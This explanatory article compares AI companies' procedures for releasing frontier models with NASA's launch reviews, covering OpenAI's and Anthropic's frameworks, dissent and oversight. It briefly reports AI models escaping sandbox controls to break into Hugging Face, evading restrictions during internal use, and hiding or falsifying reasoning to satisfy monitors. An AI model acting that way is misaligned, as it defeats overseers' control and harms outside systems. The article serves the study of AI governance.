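# How AI companies decide whether to release a frontier model, and what happens to staff who object

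## What a release decision is

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build such models, and someone at the company has to approve a model's release before the public can use it. Engineers in older industries call this a go/no-go decision, a formal choice at a fixed point to proceed with a launch or release or hold it back. The people who decide rarely have complete evidence, and colleagues who know the model well sometimes disagree with their decision.

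Outsiders see little of how AI companies decide whether to release a model. Comparable decisions at NASA, the US space agency, are publicly documented in detail because two of them ended in the loss of a space shuttle and its crew, and official investigators then read the memos and questioned the people involved. Similar records became public about the driverless-car programmes at Uber and Cruise after their cars hit pedestrians.

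### The stages of release

A company releases a model in stages over weeks or months, and each expansion of access is a separate decision.

The earliest of these decisions is whether to continue training. Much of a current model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A model can already do damage at this stage. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got round the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Two months later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have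 to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI already had a narrower rule in its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous ability, whether or not the company plans to release it.

Next comes internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment. Staff take the model out of its sealed research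 environment and use it for real work, with access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company runs on.

A model inside the company may also have fewer restraints than the version customers eventually get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that internal systems can have permissions no customer would get, such as launching training runs. They also note that a public product has version numbers and launch dates, and somebody has to approve each launch. But staff can continuously retrain an internal system and connect it to other systems, so there may be no obvious point at which anyone has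 to approve it.

After that, the company gives selected outsiders access. Some are testers, who may have little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists, among other figures, three weeks for the evaluation group METR to examine GPT-5 in 2025 and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio to examine GPT-5.5 in 2026. The two groups test for different things, so these figures don't establish a trend. Other outsiders are partners or vetted customers, such as security experts who use an especially capable model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Restricting access doesn't always keep others out. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a restricted group in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model the same day through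 a contractor's access.

General release opens the model to anyone with an account, including people who want to misuse it. But the company still runs the model on computers it controls, so it can block an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model.

Publishing the weights removes that option. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, copy it, and retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back. A company that publishes weights is therefore deciding about every later use of the model at once, including uses that depend on tools nobody has built yet.

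A model does not have to pass through all of these stages. In November 2026, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate within Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to deploy future frontier models only internally instead of releasing them to the public.

### The parts of a go/no-go procedure

Any launch procedure has to specify what triggers a review, who the reviewers are, what evidence they need, and who makes the decision. It also has to specify what conditions come with approval, how someone who disagrees gets an answer, and how to stop the release later.

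The trigger may be a date, as with a rocket launch, but for AI models it is often a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or further review under the company's policy. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A capability threshold only works as a trigger if somebody has measured the model properly. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

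The evidence consists mostly of evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. A more ambitious form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results don't settle the matter by themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, treats a one-off measurement of ability as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later draw more out of the same model. Under the framework, whether a model has crossed a threshold is ultimately a "holistic judgment", so it matters a great deal who makes it.

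The people who review a model's risks are usually not the ones who decide whether to release it, and whoever decides must also consider the schedule and budget. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the leadership can override. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to remove this override power in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

Companies often approve a release with conditions, such as a smaller group of users or closer monitoring. The most useful condition may be one that specifies when to review the decision. Under its governance framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable circumstances in which that reasoning would no longer hold. Without such a record, an approval tends to stay in place after the facts that justified it have changed.

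An employee who thinks a release decision is wrong needs a dissent channel, a recognised way to object and get an answer. An inbox that collects objections but sends no replies doesn't meet this definition. A channel may also cover less than it appears to. 日本時事新聞 reported that any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publish a safety incident, and that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements, but that rule covers disclosing incidents, not objections to releasing a model.

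Finally, a company needs a way to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies and lists conditions for halting deployment plans among the elements it found. A company that writes such a condition also needs a means of carrying it out. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the output of the company's research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time people take to notice a problem and agree about it.

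### Two ways to be wrong

A company can release a model it should have held back, or hold one back needlessly. Reducing the risk of one mistake usually raises the risk of the other, because the evidence is never good enough to rule out both.

Much of the harm from a bad launch falls on people outside the company. The harms OpenAI's governance framework is meant to prevent include a model materially contributing to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company would also face lawsuits and lose trust, but its losses could easily be a small part of the total.

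A needless hold hurts the company immediately. OpenAI wrote that tightening security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Constantin reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold, and that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed. Those measures may well have been right, but they show how caution can slow research and use more computing, whether or not it is needed. Customers also lose out if the model would have helped them write software, find a security hole or design a drug.

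A company that bears only part of the harm from an unsafe release may release a model that should be held back. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is unsafe, $L$ the loss from releasing it if it is unsafe, and $D$ the loss from holding it back if it is safe. Holding it back is better when $pL > (1-p)D$, or $p > D/(D+L)$. If $L$ is 99 times $D$, the model should be held back when the chance that it is unsafe is above 1%. But if the company bears all of $D$ and only a tenth of $L$, its own break-even point is about 9%. An executive who thinks the chance is 5% and considers only the company's interests will release the model when it should be held back, without being reckless or misreading the evidence. These numbers are invented, and customers also bear some of $D$, which makes the company more willing to hold the model back. The company is still biased toward release as long as outsiders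 bear a larger share of $L$ than of $D$.

The formula also ignores that a hold is usually easier to reverse than a release. Once a company publishes a model's weights, for example, it can never take them back. But a company may learn little from a hold about how the model behaves in real use, which is the best argument for limited release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal example. Staff had limited, monitored use of a model built to work alone for long periods, and it found ways around its restrictions that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. The argument for limited release depends on early failures being small enough to survive, which nobody can promise in advance.

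### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of its two solid-fuel boosters. On that unusually cold morning in Florida, the seals in one joint of the right-hand booster failed and let burning gas escape. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in such cold. Their managers at first supported them, then reversed the recommendation after NASA officials challenged it.

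Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 while returning from a sixteen-day mission, again killing all seven people aboard. During the launch, insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and punched a hole in the front edge of the left wing. On the way down, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the wing from inside. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and those shuttles had returned safely. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers worried about the strike asked for photographs of the wing, but the mission's managers did not obtain them.

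### How far the comparison goes

At both NASA and the AI companies, a few senior people decide under uncertainty and time pressure, and they depend on specialists who know more than they do about particular dangers. Those specialists may disagree with the decision. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that some feared executives would choose profits over safety. The report is based on anonymous sources rather than a survey, so it shows that the disagreement exists but not how common it is. NASA's cases are useful mainly for understanding who has to convince whom, and what happens to a warning as it is passed up to senior managers.

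The technical side is much less alike. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and engineers can test a joint in a cold chamber. No comparable theory connects a model's test scores to what it will do when millions of people use it. For this reason, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, conceding that "emergent complexity" at each new level of ability makes it hard for them to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Researchers also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it to satisfy monitors, whereas an O-ring behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

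Unlike a shuttle launch, a model release can be staged. A company can give a model to a hundred people and watch what happens, which gives it chances to learn and turn back that NASA's launch managers lacked. But staging can also spread one large decision over many small ones, none of which feels as serious as a decision made the night before a launch. Columbia may be the closer parallel here, since some of the most important choices on that flight came after lift-off, when people had to decide whether a new sign of trouble was worth investigating.

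Astronauts volunteer for a dangerous job, but most of the people an AI model might harm haven't agreed to the risk. If a company develops the model in secret, they don't know that the risk exists, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out. Driverless cars are a better comparison because they also endanger people who haven't agreed to the risk. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and in October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. But each of those crashes had a known place and a known vehicle, and a state government could take the cars off the road. Tracing a cyberattack or a weapon back to help from a particular model could be far harder. Driverless cars also cover millions of ordinary miles, which companies can use to estimate a crash rate,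 but there is no similar record for estimating how often AI models will cause catastrophes.

The comparison with a shuttle launch is weakest when the decision is "no", because a grounded shuttle doesn't fly, but a model withheld from the public may still be writing the company's code and helping to train its successor. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents already in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Future of Life Institute has advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use begins rather than afterwards.

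Stix and colleagues reviewed several safety-critical industries and judged the handling of dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides most similar to AI, because harm there can also spread fast, widely and irreversibly. Spaceflight may therefore be the wrong comparison for this problem. Those fields often limit access and use inside the organisation. A laboratory that works with a dangerous pathogen has to justify its precautions before the work starts, even if it never intends to release the pathogen.

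## How NASA takes a launch decision

NASA managers certify a spacecraft for launch at a formal meeting called a flight readiness review. It follows a series of smaller reviews that begins at the companies that built the hardware. NASA's 1986 process is unusually well documented because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident collected the paperwork for Challenger's last flight and questioned the people who had signed it.

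### Four levels of review

NASA numbered the shuttle's management levels from IV at the bottom to I at the top, and each level certified to the one above it that its part of the work was ready.

| Level | Who certified | What they certified |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors, such as Morton Thiokol for the boosters | In writing, that the hardware they supplied was ready to fly |
| III | NASA's project managers at the Johnson and Marshall space centres, and the director of Kennedy Space Center | That each main part of the shuttle was ready and, at Kennedy, that the launch site was too |
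| II | The shuttle programme manager at Johnson | That manufacture, assembly, testing and checkout were complete for every part |
| I | The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, at headquarters | That the whole mission was ready |

The associate administrator, Jesse Moore, started the process on 13 December 1985 by sending out a schedule, and managers at the three centres then told their staff what to prepare. Joseph Kilminster, a vice president of Morton Thiokol, signed the company's certificate for the boosters on 9 January 1986. On 15 January he and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA at Marshall, signed an endorsement of it. Moore held the Level I review the same day, with NASA's chief engineer, the centre directors and senior people from the contractors. These endorsements made up the certificate of flight readiness.

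According to a chart NASA showed the Presidential Commission, managers in such a review went through changes to the lists of critical parts and hazards, hardware that did not meet its specification, and unfinished work with a plan for finishing it. Approval could be conditional. On 23 January, Moore declared the mission ready to fly provided that staff finished the remaining work and the countdown went well.

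The commission could use the named signatures to establish afterwards who had vouched for what, but having to sign did not make anyone disclose a doubt. The commission went through several inches of paper from the whole chain of reviews and found no mention of the booster O-ring problem, although engineers at both Thiokol and Marshall had been working on it for months.

The lower levels had a lot of say over which problems were reported upwards. Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II, testified that the rules required critical problems to come to him and, through him, to Level I. But the project managers at Level III judged which problems were critical enough. The Presidential Commission noted that a broader rule before 1983 had required Level III to report all problems and trends to Level II unless the hardware involved was not critical to flight. In 1986, project offices still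 had to log every flight anomaly and send it to Aldrich's office for formal closure. The booster project did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not log it. Marshall was also buying new booster casings to test different joints, but it arranged the money directly with headquarters. Aldrich thought he would have realised something was wrong if he had seen the request.

### From the review to the countdown

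The Level I review normally took place about two weeks before launch, and new problems could come up in between. A Mission Management Team therefore took responsibility 48 hours before launch and stayed on call until the crew had left the shuttle after landing. One day before the scheduled launch, the team held the L-1 meeting to close the last open items, discuss new anomalies and hear the weather forecast. No technical issues came up at Challenger's L-1 meeting on 25 January.

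The team could also postpone a launch, as it did on 27 January because of crosswinds. It then asked its members whether anything stood in the way of trying again the next morning. Nobody mentioned the boosters. At a second meeting that afternoon, with a very cold night forecast, the team discussed drains and fire-suppression pipes freezing at the launch pad and asked everyone to call if a problem arose. Thiokol's engineers objected that night, but Moore and Aldrich did not hear about it. The last check came during the countdown, when the launch director polled the teams for a "go".

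### Limits written in advance

A launch commit criterion is a limit, on wind or temperature for instance, that NASA writes down before the countdown. A reading outside the limit normally stops the launch, but some criteria are only advisory, so managers have to discuss the reading but may go ahead. An advisory criterion applied on the night of 27 January, when rough seas had driven back the ships that were to recover the used boosters. Mulloy therefore telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 pm, and Aldrich decided to proceed.

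Mulloy did not tell Aldrich in that call about his long argument with Thiokol's engineers, which had ended a few minutes earlier. He later testified that the question of cold O-rings had broken no launch commit criterion and needed no waiver (written permission to proceed when a requirement is not met), so he considered it a Level III matter that Level III had resolved. The programme manager got a call in the middle of the night about a rule on parachutes and recovery ships, but did not hear about a danger to the crew because nobody had written a limit for it.

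On the launch pad the next morning, an inspection team measured about 8°F (−13°C) on the surface of the right-hand booster near its base. It did not report the reading because there was no criterion for surface temperature. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the commission that if the criteria had included Thiokol's proposed minimum of 53°F (12°C), he would not have launched below it.

Mulloy had objected to creating a new criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones. This was a reasonable concern, because NASA sets limits in advance partly so that people don't improvise them under pressure. But the lack of a limit for a condition doesn't show that the condition is safe. A capability threshold in an AI company's policy can miss dangers in the same way, because it triggers a review only for those that somebody thought to define.

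A launch constraint is a known, unresolved problem that staff must either fix or formally waive before the next flight. NASA placed one on the booster joints in July 1985, after a seal eroded on an earlier mission, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The commission found that NASA had no system requiring every level of management to consider such waivers, so the person responsible for the hardware could both set a constraint and waive it.

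### An authority outside the programme

NASA had tried several times to give its safety staff more independence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), traced the attempts to 1967, when Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test of Apollo 1. The offices' funding was tied to the programmes they were supposed to oversee. After Challenger, the commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created a headquarters office in 1986, but its head did not have that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes and centres for money. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, criticised this in 1990, but NASA still had not centralised the funding when Columbia was lost.

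In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation suggested requiring "three keys" for the certificate of flight readiness, held by NASA, the company operating the shuttle, and an independent safety body, so that the safety body could stop any launch. The Columbia board did not think this was perfect, but it agreed that somebody independent needed the power to halt preparations, and to intervene after launch if something went wrong.

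The board's remedy focused on technical requirements and waivers rather than the launch vote. It recommended making an independent Technical Engineering Authority responsible for the requirements and every waiver to them. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The authority would address the weakness in Challenger's launch constraint, because a project manager who wanted to fly with an unsolved problem would have to persuade an engineer who was not responsible for the schedule. The board wanted a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle flew again, followed by annual reports.

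NASA first set up an Independent Technical Authority in the office of its Chief Engineer. According to a status report on SpaceRef, the Return to Flight Task Group, which checked NASA's response to the board, concluded that this met the intent of the recommendation because it took technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control. NASA then moved to a broader arrangement. Its training slides, *Technical Authority Process* (2007), describe three technical authorities: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. Each consists of named individuals at different levels of the organisation to whom NASA delegates authority. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* present this system as the implementation of the board's recommendation.

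These people work alongside the programme manager but answer to a different line of management. NASA's *General FAQs* distinguish the programmatic line, which runs the missions, from the institutional line, which includes all three technical authorities. The programme manager focuses on carrying out the mission. According to the governance principles reproduced in NASA's *Traceability of SMARTS Requirements from Document*, the engineering authority sets technical requirements and approves any departure from them, and the safety organisation verifies that the programme complies. The engineers' independence is limited, however, because they set only the requirements below the top level. The top-level requirements belong to the headquarters directorate that runs the programmes.

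The technical authorities now also have their own money, at least at headquarters. In its budget text for 2021, *Safety, Security, and Mission Services*, NASA grouped the offices of the Chief Engineer, the Chief Health and Medical Officer, and Safety and Mission Assurance under their own heading, separate from the flight programmes. This is a real change from the arrangement the auditors criticised in 1990. But the auditors had found the dependence on programme money at the field centres, and a headquarters budget doesn't determine who pays the engineers there.

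The Chief Engineer's office is also responsible for NASA's space flight management requirements. The edition that NASA (2021) issued, with an expiry date of August 2026, is mandatory for programmes and projects. When NASA introduced the three authorities in an earlier edition, it let existing programmes request a waiver from the new rules, including those on who controls waivers, if they had a sensible alternative, documented it and got approval.

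### Artemis II, March 2026

NASA used this system for Artemis II, which was to take four astronauts around the Moon. The flight readiness review ran for two days, 11 and 12 March 2026. Engineers had recently repaired a blocked helium line, and managers decided against fueling the rocket for one more full rehearsal. Lori Glaze, who headed the responsible directorate, explained that each fueling wears the tanks a little and that NASA did not want to lose any days in its April launch window (Wattles, *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*). NASA thus openly gave its schedule as one reason for not gathering more evidence.

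NASA managers gave no figure for the risk to the Artemis II crew. The agency had published such estimates in the shuttle era, and before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022 it put the chance of losing the Orion capsule at 1 in 125. John Honeycutt, who chaired the Artemis II Mission Management Team, said he wasn't sure what these numbers meant in reality, and the rocket had flown only once. He would say only that the odds were probably worse than 1 in 50 and better than 1 in 2. NASA's reviewers had fixed criteria for many individual systems but used judgement to assess the overall risk, much as OpenAI does when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

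At the end, every team answered "go" in a formal poll, according to Dicht's *Artemis II Passes Flight Readiness Review*. Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, asked for concerns or disagreements, KWBU (2026) reported. Honeycutt told journalists that managers had also allowed some quiet time for people to raise dissenting concerns "and there were none". The astronauts said by video link that they were ready, according to SpaceQ (2026). Kshatriya and Glaze then signed the certification, as a photograph captioned *Artemis II Flight Readiness Review Certification Signing* (2026) shows. The approval was again conditional, because the launch attempt was subject to closing the remaining open work, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026).

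Polling each team is better than asking a room whether anyone disagrees, because it records an answer from every team. On the night before Challenger's launch, a NASA manager asked the people on a conference call whether anyone disagreed, and took their silence as agreement. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who had argued against launching, testified that nobody had polled him. It also matters who gets a vote, because an engineer may still disagree when the team leader says "go".

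### Whether the review is a ceremony

Staff have often spent months on the main problems before a flight readiness review, so the meeting itself may decide little. The most disputed issue for Artemis II was the heat shield. The one on the 2022 flight had come back with cracks and missing pieces, and NASA planned to fly a similar shield on a different return path. Some critics thought this change was inadequate. Jared Isaacman, the head of NASA, approved the plan before the readiness review, after a meeting of more than three hours with engineers, outside critics and two reporters, according to Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*, which relayed an Ars Technica article.

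The Challenger investigation supports the objection to some extent. In an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report, NASA's Pre-Launch Activities Team found that managers had followed the established procedures and still failed to address the critical problem with the boosters. The team blamed the "delta" approach, in which reviewers look mainly at what has changed since earlier flights. If the original engineering was wrong, such a review gives reviewers no reason to reexamine it. A repeated problem also seems less important each time managers hear about it. Aldrich found figures on O-ring erosion in the papers for one 1984 flight, then a reference back to those figures in early 1985, and after that only remarks that the erosion had happened again and was of no concern. During the decision to launch Challenger, nobody reported the erosion on the previous flight.

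Seventeen years later, the Columbia board criticised NASA for processes that produced "massive amounts of data and unwarranted consensus" but little effective communication. It had expected safety staff to be deeply engaged in the flight readiness review, but found them silent. The technical authorities have not fully fixed these problems. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), in February 2026 NASA placed the 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in its most serious class of mishap, and investigators blamed leadership and culture as well as hardware. NASA had launched without fully understanding the risks from the capsule's thrusters. The Space Review quoted the finding that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds".

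There is also evidence that the review meeting can affect the launch decision. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle programme manager whom Wattles quoted, recalled that good reviews lasted two days or more, involved sometimes acrimonious debate, and could end in a decision to stand down and fix a problem. The Pre-Launch Activities Team and the Presidential Commission both put most of the blame on the information that reached the meeting. The team judged the structure of the review sound, and the commission thought that Challenger might well not have launched when it did if the review papers had clearly stated the engineers' doubts.

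Settling a problem early is often sensible, since nobody can redesign a heat shield in two days. Who knows about the problem matters more than when it is settled. Isaacman decided the heat shield question as head of the agency, with critics present, and managers went over it again at the readiness review while the crew listened. Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint six times without the two levels of management above him knowing, and the teams then certified Challenger as ready too.

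## Who reviews and who decides at the AI companies

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's policy on catastrophic risks. Many other employees test the model, write up the results and check the reasoning, but neither company's published procedure lets them block a release. NASA's technical authorities have more power, because a programme manager needs their agreement to relax a technical requirement.

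The published procedures make it much easier to establish who was supposed to decide than to find out how the discussion went.

### Which rules OpenAI is using

OpenAI sets out its release procedure in its *Preparedness Framework*. The second version dates from April 2025, and the company promised to revise it in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the planned revision to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early signs that the Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices. None of the announcements listed on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November is a new version, so the 2025 version still appears to be in force, along with some extra reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November.

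### From test results to a recommendation

The *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a High threshold, for models that make existing dangers significantly worse, and a Critical threshold, for models that create a new kind of danger. OpenAI considers only harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's governance framework sets a much lower bar of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the two documents can cover different risks from the same model.

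OpenAI must review a release if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold and the company has not already dealt with the risk in an earlier report. Every frontier model it plans to release meets this test. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) can also meet it if it is much more capable than earlier ones, even if only staff will use it. A model already on sale may need a new review if OpenAI wants to publish its weights or let customers retrain it. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

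Staff begin with automated tests, choosing in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. They test a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try to get round the model's refusals. The tests on biological weapons, for example, cover the process from the first idea to the release of the agent, including troubleshooting laboratory work. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company relies on automation partly because it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and testing has to keep up with the releases.

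The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities. It isn't bound by the test scores and can, for instance, give a result less weight if it decides the test was badly designed.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each. They then estimate how well those safeguards work and how much risk is left, and note any weaknesses in their evidence. The group can recommend the release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release.

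Under the framework, the group should make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This may spare OpenAI pointless tests. But it also means that the safety reviewers have to consider the drawbacks of delay, which the leadership will consider anyway, so those drawbacks may be counted twice.

OpenAI expects that most releases will need few new safeguards because they can reuse those from earlier releases. This avoids wasteful retesting of the same filter, but a flaw in the original work may escape notice, as with NASA's "delta" reviews. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this problem by requiring safeguards to be re-examined when there is reasonable evidence that they aren't working, though somebody still has to notice that evidence and recognise what it means.

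### The Safety Advisory Group and the leadership

Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to renewable one-year terms and chooses its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so one person can settle the group's recommendation when members disagree. The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decision and reasoning, but has no rule about recording votes or minority views. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, although OpenAI may leave out highly sensitive information.

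The recommendation then goes to the leadership, which makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The leadership can also decide without the group's participation. OpenAI's explanation is that the group has no power to "filibuster", or hold up a decision by prolonging the discussion. The concern is fair, since a committee that could delay its answer indefinitely would have a veto that nobody had given it. OpenAI could have addressed this by setting a deadline for the group's advice, but its rule lets the leadership go ahead without any.

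The framework does not require the leadership to tell the group why it rejected a recommendation. However, OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, with redactions where necessary, and the governance framework requires it to document why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. OpenAI could do both without mentioning that its reviewers had advised against the release.

The group's members also depend on the leadership for their positions, as NASA's safety offices depended on the shuttle programme for money. A member who often recommends delay has no assurance of a second term. This dependence doesn't make members timid, and people inside the company can see an unreleased model and its test results earlier than any outsider. The board is the main check on the leadership and can reverse a decision. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the chair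 of the board's safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay.

### Before OpenAI's staff can use a model

The 2025 framework mainly covers public releases, but it also requires safeguards before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cybersecurity ability, in case the model acts against the company's wishes. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal deployment only in some cases, to address the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

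Under the process OpenAI described in November 2026, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from the research environment to use by staff, and another before it is released to outside users, 日本時事新聞 reported. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, OpenAI can stop training or hold back the release.

Before staff use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI checks for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. It also replays records of employees' work with Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model would behave on real tasks. This should help OpenAI catch the kind of failures that its earlier tests missed and that limited use by staff exposed in July.

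OpenAI also tests how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes "I will cheat on this test" in its reasoning before cheating is easier to catch than one that cheats without revealing it there. Alignment tests can miss rare failures, so the company needs to know whether its monitors would catch them later.

Before a public release, staff run more alignment and safety tests and use automated attacks to look for weaknesses. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. Staff review the monitoring alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed. Internal deployment therefore needs its own review and also provides evidence for the next decision, some of which a company loses if it rushes this stage.

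It is less clear who decides whether staff can use a model. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage and that a board committee oversees the process, but it does not identify who gives final approval. The rule for public releases is stricter, requiring the group to review every model that the *Preparedness Framework* covers.

### Astra in August 2026

OpenAI's decisions about Astra are the best public example of the procedure in use. In early August, a few days of internal testing showed large advances in programming and cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after considering these results and experts' assessments, it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. It did not wait for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold, which fits its stated practice of sometimes treating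 a model as having crossed one when it can't rule this out.

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development when a model reaches the Critical threshold, until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to all work involving Astra. It reported on 18 August that a significant number of training and testing jobs were still paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Other Astra jobs already met the new requirements and continued.

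On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level and that it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections.

An outsider could not check that judgement against the 2025 framework, which gives examples of adequate safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. By September the company had set much stricter security requirements and published some of them, so it was not simply ignoring its rule. But it was still working out the requirements while deciding whether Astra met them. In that situation, people who badly want to release a model may settle on requirements they already know it can meet, even if nobody intends to lower the standard.

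### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic organises its procedure around a risk report that covers many models at once. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models that the public can use, as well as internal models that could pose much greater risks than earlier ones because they might act against the company's wishes or could automate AI research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

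Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft. They describe how a catastrophe might happen, what the tests found, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. They also have to explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risk. Other employees then criticise the draft, looking especially for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

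The report and the internal comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the development and release plans that depend on it can go ahead. They must then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust normally receive the decision after it is made, but they must approve the report if the argument for proceeding depends heavily on the risks from other companies' models.

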